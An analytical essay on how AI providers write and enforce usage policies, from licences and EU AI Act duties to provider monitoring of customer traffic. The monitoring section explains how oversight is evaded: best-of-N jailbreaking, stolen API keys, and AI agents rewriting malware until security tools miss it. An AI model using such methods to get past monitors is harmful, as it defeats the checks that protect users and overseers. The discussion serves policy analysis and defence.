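The wording of these licences does not help much. Open RAIL-M, for example, requires anyone who passes the model on to include the use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own terms. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a commentary on that clause, interprets it as a duty to make the restrictions enforceable, not a duty to enforce them. The clause does not make clear who could enforce them. By default, the parties to an agreement can enforce it, and the owner of intellectual property can sue for infringement. An infringement claim might let the original developer take legal action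 against Lodgerank, contrary to Downing's view, but only if the model contains any intellectual property.

Google's licence for its Gemma models takes a simpler approach. Anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative must give the recipient a copy of the agreement, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Recipients at least learn that restrictions exist, provided that everyone along the way remembers to include the agreement.

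Developers who build on AI models often seem to forget to pass on the restrictions in the models' licences. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared the licence labels at each end. Projects kept the label of AI-specific licences, the kind that restrict uses, in 0.4% of cases. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 4.2% in a different sample. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence of this kind, and 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped it.

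These numbers measure which licences programmers put on their code, not whether they follow the model's restrictions. A programmer can release her own code under a permissive licence and still obey every restriction on the model inside it. But the model's original terms are probably not being passed on, even though AI licences commonly require an application to include them whatever licence its own code has. Carelessness may explain much of this, since for 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications, the 2025 study's prototype tool could find a compatible licence that the programmer might have chosen instead.

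Klyman counters that legal risk will keep most companies in line, but this is a prediction, and the nearest evidence casts some doubt on it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets that major organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, had published under permissive labels. Those licences require little beyond keeping the licence text and a copyright notice with the work, yet only 7 of the 462 had both, even though these companies have plenty of lawyers. However, nobody is likely to sue over a missing notice, and a company that overlooks one may take a ban on covert surveillance far more seriously.

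The legal risk may be smaller than it looks. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order against a user who broke its terms, despite obvious opportunities to do so. When websites used open image models to make intimate pictures of people without their consent, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the sites' owners, but the models' developers did not. Developers may also have a selfish reason not to sue. Many trained their models on material scraped from websites, possibly against those sites' terms, and a ruling that such terms are strictly enforceable could be used against them.

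Even if Klyman is right about most companies, he is much less likely to be right about the vendor that left Anthropic because it wanted to sell ten-second decisions.

### Rules that exist only on paper

A supplier that fears losing customers can leave a rule on its website without enforcing it, rather than repeal it. The supplier keeps its customers, still looks responsible and saves the cost of investigations. Klyman raises the possibility that some firms publish a policy as a kind of public relations statement, since it costs them nothing if they don't invest in enforcement. He also reports that Google disclosed taking no enforcement action under its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. Google may not have been looking for misuse, or it may have dealt with misuse under other rules. Outsiders, including rival suppliers, have no good way to tell, so a firm that spends money on enforcement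 gets little credit for it.

Conduct requirements are the easiest to neglect, because the supplier would have to actively look for breaches, and it can fail to do so without anyone making a decision.

Even an unenforced rule can change behaviour. Most users are not bad actors, as Klyman says, and may follow a policy simply because they don't want to do what it forbids. A company's lawyers will usually advise it to obey the contracts it has signed, regardless of how often the other side checks. A published rule also limits what the supplier can say later. If a journalist finds a screening app that skips the review, Anthropic cannot claim it saw nothing wrong with that, and has to act or explain why it won't. For hosted models, the absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that suppliers don't enforce their rules, because closing an account is much quicker than suing.

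This works better on Lodgerank, which may have a lawyer who reads the policy, than on a landlord who could save five hours of checking.

### The precedent of factory labour codes

Global brands have tried to police their supply chains in much the same way. A company such as Nike buys from hundreds of competing factories. A factory that pays for safer machines on its own may lose orders to a cheaper one, but Nike can demand safer machines from all of them. The workers, like Lodgerank's applicants, are not parties to the contract that is meant to protect them. If a powerful firm could fix this problem by writing a code and checking compliance, we should see the results in these factories.

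*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) examined whether monitoring Nike's suppliers improved working conditions and increased enforcement of labour rights. It used factory audits from 1998 to 2005, covering more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. Nike had put substantial money and staff into the effort, but monitoring alone appeared to produce only limited results.

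Conditions did seem to improve significantly where monitoring came with practical help. Locke and colleagues point to measures that addressed what they regard as root causes of poor conditions, by enabling suppliers to schedule their work better and to raise quality and efficiency. For example, a factory that plans badly may rely on excessive overtime to meet its deadlines. An inspector can record the overtime, but it will return with the next late order unless somebody fixes the planning.

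Locke and Greg Distelhorst later found that factories that improved their compliance saw their orders rise by about 4% on average, or roughly $110,000, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *University study suggests compliance with labor standards benefits companies* (2018). The effect was especially strong in clothing, where brands face more social pressure. This suggests that buyers can reward better factories with more orders, which the sceptics' argument leaves out. But the average does not show that the orders covered the cost of the improvements, or that every brand rewarded them.

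AI providers cannot reward good behavior with bigger orders, as Nike can with its factories, because their customers pay them. Anthropic could offer careful vendors a discount, but that would reduce its revenue. Punishment also costs a provider more. A brand that drops a factory can place the order elsewhere and still sell the shoes, whereas a provider that drops a vendor loses the vendor's fees, possibly to a competitor.

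The practical help is easier to copy. If Claude's ranking showed the exact line of a payslip or reference behind each reason, a landlord might check each application in one minute instead of five, cutting the review from five hours to one. She would then have much less to gain by skipping it. This seems a more promising use of Locke's findings than extra monitoring, especially since nobody visits the landlord the way brands' auditors could visit a factory.

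The precedent is a poor guide to outright prohibitions. Nike needed inspectors because it could not build its code of conduct into factory equipment. A model developer can train some of its bans into the model, though imperfectly, and needs no inspectors for those.

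## The case that public law should set the limits

A supplier that enforced every rule and lost no customers would still face the objection that nobody authorized a private company to decide what society may do with AI. Anthropic alone decided, for example, that a qualified person must review an AI's ranking of rental applicants. No legislature voted on this rule, the applicants had no say in it, and Anthropic can withdraw it on thirty days' notice.

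Some people who share this objection think suppliers should permit whatever the law permits. Others want the law to require suppliers to restrict and check their customers, so that an applicant's protection no longer depends on what each company chooses.

### Rules made by contract

Legal scholars call rule-making by contract "private ordering". *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2025) examines the terms of 13 generative-AI services as they stood between January and March 2023. The services included ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. The terms were more alike across countries, company sizes and types of model than the researchers had expected. They suspect that many small providers copied the style of social media companies.

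Users of every service carried full liability if an output infringed somebody's copyright. Many providers threatened to ban users who broke the rules. They kept the final decision even where community moderators helped, and Midjourney told its users, "We are not a democracy."

Edwards and colleagues call this pattern the "platformisation paradigm". The provider presents itself as a neutral intermediary, like a website that hosts other people's posts, and leaves the risk with the user. They reject the comparison because a model produces content itself rather than storing what users upload. Their article opens with the writer Cory Doctorow's remark that people can live either by rules that accountable officials make in public or by "rules made in private by shareholder-accountable executives".

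Coding tools show a similar pattern three years later. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents from nine providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. The providers generally gave users whatever rights they had in the generated code and made users responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful. Anthropic's consumer terms also capped its total liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid. Treude thinks this division makes sense when a programmer reviews each suggestion, but less sense when an agent carries out a long series of changes by itself, because the terms still treat everything the agent does as the user's own act.

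Neither study covers the contracts that Lodgerank signs. Edwards and colleagues could not obtain terms between businesses in the time they had, though they think similar imbalances of power are likely between large providers and small firms. Both studies are also better evidence of who carries the risk than of who should write the rules, since a supplier could accept unlimited liability and still have no mandate to decide how the police may follow a suspect.

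### Permitting whatever the law permits

People who think public law should set the limits argue that a model supplier should be more like an electricity company, which does not ask what its customers are making. The Pentagon took this position when it demanded that Anthropic accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses".

Surveillance is the clearest example. A legislature may have debated when the police can track someone without consent and decided that they need a judge's approval. AWS's policy follows that decision, while Anthropic's consent rule can prohibit the use of the company's models for tracking that a judge has approved. Voters who dislike the law can elect people to change it, but they can't vote on Anthropic's policy.

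A law also reaches people whom no supplier can. If five hours of checking is worthwhile, a legislature can require it of every landlord, including those who rank tenants with a spreadsheet or run Qwen on their own computers. On this view, Anthropic should not overrule a landlord who acts lawfully until the legislature does so.

The usual reply is that suppliers are also free to choose whom they serve. A company that refuses to help build weapons does not forbid anyone else to build them. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that regulators should protect a version of this freedom by letting suppliers exclude their products from uses that European law classes as high-risk, provided they say so clearly. Schnurr wrote the paper for a think-tank series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an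 interest in keeping that choice.

This reply works best when customers can go elsewhere. Klyman's survey found large differences between developers' policies, so a business that one supplier refuses may well find another. But the case for upstream restraint depends on a few firms supplying everyone. If ten vendors cannot avoid a rule, it affects them much as a law would and needs a better justification than a company's freedom to turn away business. The rule is easier to justify if vendors can easily avoid it by switching suppliers, but it then protects fewer applicants.

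The law may also arrive long after the technology. Edwards and colleagues, who prefer legislation, concede that it moves slowly and that private rule-making is probably still the most significant form of governance for foundation models. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. Under an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a supplier that permitted every lawful use would have no rule of its own against uses that European legislators have already decided need safeguards.

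People who want public law to set the limits also have to say whose law counts. If a supplier sells in fifty countries and permits whatever is legal in each, a repressive government could use its model to track dissidents as long as it had legalised the practice. Defenders of this view can answer that export controls should deal with such customers. But they are then conceding that local law is not always enough, and relying on the supplier's own government to make the necessary exceptions.

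### Obliging suppliers to restrict and check

Those who want binding duties on suppliers also start from democratic authority. Edwards and colleagues write that the risks should arguably be controlled by "democratically made legislation not self-preferencing private ordering". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study with funding from Microsoft. They point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, while customers know the use but may not know the weaknesses. They would keep the regulated business, such as a bank, primarily responsible, but would also make its suppliers responsible in proportion to what each contributes to the risk, knows about it and can do to prevent it.

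A law could require every supplier to impose the same review. The ten screening vendors could then no longer avoid it by leaving Anthropic for a laxer supplier, as the sceptics argue they can now. The law would still have to deal with models that vendors run themselves. Any mistake in it would also affect the whole market, whereas customers can avoid one supplier's bad rule by leaving.

Edwards and colleagues suggest two ways to put providers' terms under public control. One is to extend the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, to foundation models. Providers would then have to publish clear rules, give reasons for their moderation decisions and enforce their terms with due regard for users' fundamental rights. These duties would help Lodgerank challenge an unfair suspension, but they would do little for an applicant who doesn't use Claude.

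The other remedy is modelled on China, where a generative-AI service needs the regulator's approval before it can open to the public. Developers submit their terms as part of the application. Edwards and colleagues think such a process could standardise terms and remove abusive ones. It would also give the government an easy way to impose restrictions that serve its own interests, so this remedy for private power depends on how well the public can control the regulator.

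Reed and colleagues also warn that regulating businesses that use AI could discourage them from monitoring it. A business that monitors its system closely collects evidence that may later make it liable, while one that barely looks can plausibly claim ignorance. A model supplier could face the same incentive. If the law obliged Anthropic to act only on misuse it knew about, Anthropic would have a reason to monitor less closely.

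### What the AI Act makes model providers document

The AI Act does not tell model suppliers which customers to refuse. It makes them record certain facts about their models and pass some of them on. Article 53 requires two sets of documents, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes as a way to inform both regulators and the businesses that build on a model:

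1. The provider of a general-purpose model prepares technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI to the Act lists what it must contain.
2. The provider prepares a second set for companies that put the model into their own AI systems. Annex XII lists the contents, which should help those companies understand what the model can and cannot do.

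Both annexes include the acceptable-use policies that apply to the model. A business customer would normally already have these in its contract, so including them mainly benefits the regulator, which can ask for a record of what the supplier told its customers they could do.

The AI Office has limited access to that record. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) contains the transparency chapter of the code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. Under the code, the AI Office sees its part of the documentation only on request. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary. A national authority that wants to check a high-risk system built on another company's model goes through the AI Office, and anyone who receives the information must keep it confidential.

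So the Act could make a private policy easier to inspect without making it stricter. A supplier whose policy is one vague sentence can comply by documenting that sentence. Reed and colleagues also note that the information will be generic. For example, a developer has to document known bias in its training data but does not have to predict how the risks of a bank's system in Frankfurt will differ from those in London.

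### Contracts for high-risk systems

The Act does more where the final product is high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment but does not name selecting private tenants, though a product that assesses applicants' creditworthiness may fall under another entry. Anthropic's policy is broader here because it expressly covers tenant ranking.

Suppose Lodgerank launches a European product that ranks job applicants. Under the Act, Lodgerank is the "provider" of this system and is responsible for managing risks, testing for bias, keeping logs and designing for human oversight. But Lodgerank did not train Claude and cannot answer every question about it.

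*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist based on the Act's requirements, developed with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. It is for a recruitment system that uses another company's model to read CVs, score candidates and produce a shortlist. Its questions include whether the outside model might introduce discriminatory bias when it prepares the data, and how the company tracks the versions of the components it uses. A vendor can run its own tests, but may need the model's supplier to explain a result or warn it of an update.

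Article 25(4) addresses this gap by requiring the vendor and its supplier to specify in a written contract what information, capabilities, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 25(4)*, this must be enough to let the vendor "fully comply" with the Act. The article exempts free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose models.

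An acceptable-use policy passes duties down the supply chain, while Article 25(4) requires the supplier to give a vendor the help it needs to carry out such duties. For Lodgerank, that help might be test results showing how Claude handles CVs from different countries, or a contact at Anthropic who can investigate when the rankings suddenly change.

The article is harder to apply when there are several suppliers. It refers only to agreements between the vendor and each supplier, but a vendor may not know all of its suppliers. An AI agent might call an outside search engine while it runs, and the search company would not know that it was contributing to a hiring decision. Schnurr proposes that each company deal with its direct suppliers, which would then collect what they need from their own. Lodgerank has an easier task than many firms because the Bedrock terms already give it a contract with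 Anthropic as well as AWS.

Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the vendor concerning the high-risk system. This would exempt the search company, but it might also exempt the developer of an open-weight model that a vendor has downloaded. He would also let vendors request only what they need to meet a specific legal obligation, partly because a supplier with thousands of customers could otherwise get more questions than it can handle. Where the answer would reveal a trade secret, he suggests that a trusted third party check it and give the vendor an assurance. He also considers sending such information to regulators instead of the vendor, but says Article 25(4) gives no independent basis for this.

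Standard contracts could settle many of these details. Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms but does not require it to, and sets no deadline. In June 2026, Schnurr still treated these terms as a future project. The European Commission (2025) has circulated model clauses for high-risk AI, but they are for public authorities buying AI systems, and they carry a disclaimer that they are a working document and not the Commission's official position.

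A legal duty to help high-risk customers also gives suppliers a reason to stop serving them. Schnurr warns that suppliers may withdraw if the duty seems uncertain or excessive, which would be especially serious in fields such as medicine. He proposes letting suppliers avoid the duty by banning high-risk uses in their terms, so public law could make private policies more restrictive than anyone intended. But a supplier could not rely on such a ban if it had a contract concerning the system and had marketed its product for that use, or knowingly accepted it. By that test, a supplier whose policy sets conditions for ranking job applicants could hardly claim to have excluded that use.

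The Act also regulates the employer that uses the ranking. Reed and colleagues explain that an organisation using a high-risk system must provide competent human oversight, follow the system's instructions and suspend its use if risks emerge. Anthropic's review duty applies to the employer only through Lodgerank's terms. If Lodgerank wrote that duty into its instructions, an employer that ignored it could be breaking the law as well as a contract.

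Public law also gives the person being ranked a right that Lodgerank's supply contracts do not. Punzi and colleagues point to Article 86, which entitles people subject to high-risk systems to a meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the system.

### Know-your-customer duties for computing

Banks must already verify who their customers are, a process called a know-your-customer check. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require the same checks from companies that rent out computing power. The requirement would apply above a threshold set to cover developers of the most advanced models and exempt smaller customers. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. They could also cut off a customer's access at any time, which a chip seller cannot do after a sale.

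*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader role for cloud companies, which would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and act against those that broke the rules. The proposal relies largely on information that providers already have, which can indicate whether a customer is training or running a model and how much computing power it has used.

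The US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. According to the law firm DWT's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*, the rule would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, take responsibility for their foreign resellers' compliance, and report foreign transactions that could result in a large AI model with the potential for malicious cyber activity.

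The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected to the proposed rule in *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy*. A provider cannot identify its foreign customers without asking its American customers to prove that they are American. It would also have to store foreign customers' addresses, payment details and records of when they used the service, and give some of this information to the government without the subpoena that existing privacy law requires. The comment period ended in April 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, and it is unclear whether the Commerce Department still intends to complete the rule.

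The department has since pursued customer checks through export controls on chips. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires, as one condition of exporting certain advanced chips to China or Macau, that the recipient screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are based in, or controlled from, China or other listed countries. The supplier needs a licence if the data centre will give such customers more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that this amount equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200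 chips.

If a data centre declines or is unable to give enough information, the department presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The rule is in force while the department considers comments, but its legal footing is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing power. The department also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but the bill has not become law.

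Identity checks could help a supplier enforce its own policy, because verified names and owners would make it harder for a banned customer to return through a new company. But the November rule depends on nationality and the amount of computing power, not on what the customer does. It would not cover a Chicago firm that used a small amount of computing power to discriminate against tenants.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule may also require suppliers to know about their customers' customers, including who owns them and how they use the computing power. Existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to that information.

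## What providers can see of their customers' use

Somebody has to check whether Lodgerank and its landlords follow the rule on human review, whether a company or a legislature wrote it. When a product runs on a hosted model, most of the provider's evidence is the prompts the product sends and the outputs it receives. Software does most of the checking, and people read very little of this traffic.

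### From sign-up to human review

Most customers face little scrutiny when they sign up. Microsoft requires a registration form only from customers who want to use a restricted model or change a model's filters or abuse monitoring. Anthropic runs extra checks for particular models and uses. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, only approved partners can use its Mythos models. Security researchers can also apply for adjusted filters through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's policy allows a request to find the weak points in a company's network only if the company agreed to the test. The programme helps establish this, because the request reads the same either way.

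An identity check shows who opened the account, which may not be who is using it. A customer's software identifies itself to the model with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who stole AI keys from companies' software vendors and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a thief stole Lodgerank's key, his requests would appear to come from Lodgerank.

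Providers then run classifiers on the traffic. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (June 2026) describes a classifier as an algorithm that assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence to content. Microsoft checks prompts and outputs in real time and can filter out harmful ones before they reach the user. For images of child abuse, providers also use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. Anthropic uses both methods on its own services and reported 5,005 pieces of content to the American clearing house for such material in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

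Hash matching finds only images that somebody has already catalogued, while a classifier can catch new material but makes more mistakes. For example, a nurse who asks about fatal doses may trigger the same filter as someone planning a poisoning. Anthropic tells users that a blocked output does not by itself mean they broke the policy.

Providers therefore also look for patterns across an account. Microsoft scores how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the customer seems to intend it. Repeated attempts to jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions) raise the score. Some attacks are visible only in these patterns. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one works. A single version may look like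 a clumsy question, so the provider has to keep the prompts and compare them to see the attack.

One account may also carry requests from many people. Microsoft offers deployers a tool for spotting abusive end users, but the tool relies on user information that the deployer sends with each request. Unless Lodgerank labels its requests by landlord, 500 landlords look to the provider like one customer making many requests.

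Human review comes last. At Microsoft, a second AI model usually checks a sample of the suspicious traffic first. Employees read it if that model is not confident enough or is unavailable, and they need a manager's approval and a secured computer to do so. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read retained conversations with its most capable models, for instance after software has flagged them, and logs each access in a record that the reviewers cannot change. These limits protect customers' privacy, but they also mean that reviewers will probably never see a violation the software misses.

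Outsiders can report what the software misses. Anthropic takes reports of inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs by email, and Microsoft has a portal for reporting abuse. An applicant might notice, for example, that her rejection arrived one minute after she applied, too soon for anyone to have read her application. But Lodgerank does not have to name its supplier, so she might not know which company to report the problem to.

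### Why most flags can be wrong

Violators are rare among a big provider's customers, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to violators. Its software flags 90% of the violators and, by mistake, 0.5% of everyone else:

- 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 violators
- 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995 innocent accounts

Of the 5,895 flags, 900 are correct, or about 15%. The software wrongly flags only one innocent account in 200, but innocent accounts outnumber violators 999 to 1.

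Catching more violators hardly improves this figure. If the software flagged all 1,000, about 17% of the flags would be right. Reducing the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would instead raise the share to 64%, but this usually means requiring stronger evidence before flagging an account, which lets more violators through.

A second check can help more. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the flagged violators and clear 95% of the flagged innocents. That leaves 855 violators and about 250 innocent accounts still flagged, so 77% of the remaining flags are correct. The second check adds little, however, if the reviewers make the same mistakes as the software, such as flagging a novelist's murder scene. At ten minutes a flag, the reviewers would also need almost 1,000 hours, which may be why Microsoft has a second model check flags before its employees do.

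Real providers can face larger numbers. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. In the example, the software also misses 100 violators and the reviewers wrongly clear another 45, leaving 145 undetected. The provider can count its flags, but it has no list of these 145.

### What the threat reports can show

Since March 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly published accounts of misuse that it found and stopped. The September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers December 2025 to August 2026. Its cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs.

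The report shows that monitoring can reveal an operation in great detail. Anthropic describes one group of hackers whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. They used AI to build phishing sites, write malware and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected one of their programs, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. Anthropic identified one operator's alias and more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, that the group had targeted or planned to target.

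Anthropic could see so much because the hackers used AI at every stage. An attacker who asked Claude for help with one harmless-looking script and did the rest elsewhere would leave Anthropic far less evidence. The cases therefore probably overrepresent people who rely heavily on Claude and take few precautions.

The cases also give little indication of how common misuse is, since Anthropic describes them as its most notable and novel, not as typical. They don't show how much harm the monitoring prevented, either. The attackers with the stolen key used it for about three weeks, and in another breach the same criminal network went from first access to bulk data theft in only hours.

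Anthropic also reports that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved its Fable or Mythos models. It says these models have safeguards that make them much less useful for cyberattacks. The safeguards may well be part of the reason, but Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so no customer could have misused it in the first six of the nine months. Any misuse that Anthropic didn't detect would also be missing from its report.

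A provider could estimate how much misuse it misses by having testers break the rules through ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many it catches. It could also check how many of the abusive operations discovered by outsiders it already knew about. If journalists and security firms found 50 operations that used Claude and Anthropic already knew of 30, Anthropic's detection rate would be around 60%. But outsiders tend to find conspicuous operations, which the provider's software may also find more easily, so the true rate could be lower.

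### What each route reveals, and to whom

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. Lodgerank deals with the landlord but may never hear from the applicant, and Anthropic may know nothing about either. What a supplier can see depends on contracts and account settings as well as technology, so use of the same model can be supervised very differently depending on where a customer buys it.

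When a customer buys directly from Anthropic, its traffic goes to Anthropic, which also wrote the rules. For the Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic keeps all prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default, and longer if they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it. Automated systems scan the retained data. For Anthropic's other models, retention depends on the customer's agreement and settings.

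On Bedrock, AWS does the monitoring. It runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot access. In June 2026, AWS still described its abuse detection as fully automated, with no storage of prompts or outputs and no human review. Fable 5 became available on Bedrock that month with a new condition that customers let AWS keep their traffic and share it with Anthropic.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic no longer receives the traffic of customers who use Fable, but those customers must now let AWS keep it for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review it. The October 2026 edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits that review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only flagged traffic.

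AWS stores nothing for monitoring from Claude Opus 4.8, whichever setting the customer chooses. If Lodgerank used that model, a classifier could still check each ranking as it passed through, but neither AWS nor Anthropic could review past rankings. Anthropic would have to rely on AWS to notice a breach of Anthropic's policy. In June AWS said it might share classifier statistics with developers, but the October edition, which covers AWS's European cloud, does not repeat this. It is therefore unclear how much Anthropic learns about its customers on Bedrock.

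Microsoft monitors OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud and gives OpenAI no access to the prompts or outputs. It also processes the traffic for most other developers' hosted models itself and does not pass it to the developers. Claude is an exception because, according to Microsoft, Anthropic operates the model on Foundry and processes the data. InfoQ (2026) reports that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety team even if the customer chooses the version hosted on Azure. Anthropic's staff may therefore see a suspicious request made through Foundry but not the same request made through Bedrock.

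Some customers dislike this. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who works with Dutch financial firms and whose client, a large bank, bars Claude on Foundry because of how it handles data. The claim is anonymous, but it suggests that a supplier that watches its customers more closely can lose business, even from those who don't intend to break its rules.

Microsoft lets customers with highly sensitive data apply for an exemption from parts of its abuse monitoring. They have to meet extra eligibility criteria, so Microsoft learns more about them before agreeing to see less of their use. If it approves the exemption, it stops storing their prompts for abuse monitoring and its staff do not review them. Automated checks may continue while the model processes each request, though Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately. If it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, it may ask the customer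 to accept human review again.

### Monitoring without keeping the data

Zero data retention, under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, involves a similar trade-off. Classifiers can still check each request, but the provider loses most of its ability to connect requests over time. In a best-of-N attack, for example, it could check and delete several hundred versions of the same prompt without comparing them.

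For that reason, Anthropic initially refused zero data retention for Fable. Many companies in regulated industries found that difficult, so Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, which it describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer keeps the logs in cloud storage that it controls, and Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. The software sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the traffic. Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, which on Bedrock lasts until the end of the year.

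Sending the warning to the customer should work well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen wants to know, and its security staff can recognise an odd request faster than Anthropic could. It works much less well if the customer is breaking the rules, because the warning then goes to the suspect. Anthropic limits who is eligible, and during the temporary arrangement it still applies its enforcement systems to all traffic. It may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse.

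When a business downloads an open-weight model, the developer cannot see at all how the business uses it. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* states that whoever downloads a model chooses where it runs and is responsible for how it processes data.

| Route | Traffic kept for monitoring | Whose staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable, direct from Anthropic | All, for at least 30 days by default | Anthropic's |
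| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All, for up to 30 days | AWS's, if flagged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | None | Nobody's |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Samples of suspicious traffic | Microsoft's |
| The same, with an exemption | None | Nobody's |
| Claude under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | A rolling window, which the customer can store itself | The customer's |
| Downloaded open-weight model | None that the developer receives | Nobody's at the developer |

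### Rules that leave no trace in the traffic

Even complete logs would not let a provider check every rule. A prompt asking Claude to design a bomb shows the violation, but one asking it to analyse someone's movements may not show whether that person consented to being tracked. It is harder still to check whether Lodgerank's landlords review the rankings, because any review happens after Claude has finished.

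The traffic looks the same whether a landlord spends five hours checking a ranking or accepts it in five seconds. The duty to tell applicants about the AI is just as hard to check, because Lodgerank can put the notice in a letter or on a screen that isn't sent to Claude. All seven areas in Anthropic's September report involve prohibited uses, and none involves a customer that skipped a required review.

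A provider can occasionally tell from traffic that nobody reviewed a decision. If Lodgerank also let Claude send the rejection emails, and Claude sent them seconds after making the ranking, nobody could have checked the ranking first. But Lodgerank could hide this by having a separate program send the emails, and even an hour's delay would not prove that anyone had checked the ranking.

Researchers were looking for indirect signs of misuse before most of today's AI products existed. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), Javadi and colleagues considered which patterns of use might warrant a closer look. Their follow-up, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* (2021), called these patterns "misuse indicators" and treated them as a reason to investigate further.

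For Lodgerank, one such indicator could be the volume of applications. If it ranks 6,000 applicants a day, reviewing them properly at five minutes each would take 500 hours. A thousand landlords could do that in half an hour each, but three letting agents could not do it at all. The provider sees 6,000 applications in either case, unless Lodgerank labels each request with the landlord who made it. Requiring vendors to send such labels would make some missing reviews detectable without anyone watching the landlords.

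Providers can also ask customers how they use a model. AWS may request information about how a customer uses Bedrock and whether it complies with the relevant policies, and may suspend a customer that does not reply. It could ask Lodgerank who reviewed each ranking, how long they took and how often they changed the order. Lodgerank could forge these records, but that takes more effort than skipping a review, and a vendor caught forging them could not claim to have misunderstood the rule.

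How often a supplier would have to ask depends on how much a vendor could lose. In the earlier ten-vendor market, a vendor that secretly skips the review may gain 4. If the supplier catches it and cuts it off, it might lose a year's profit of 9. Skipping the review is then profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 4/9, or about 44%. If the vendor would lose four years' profit, or 36, a chance of just over 11% is enough to make skipping unprofitable.

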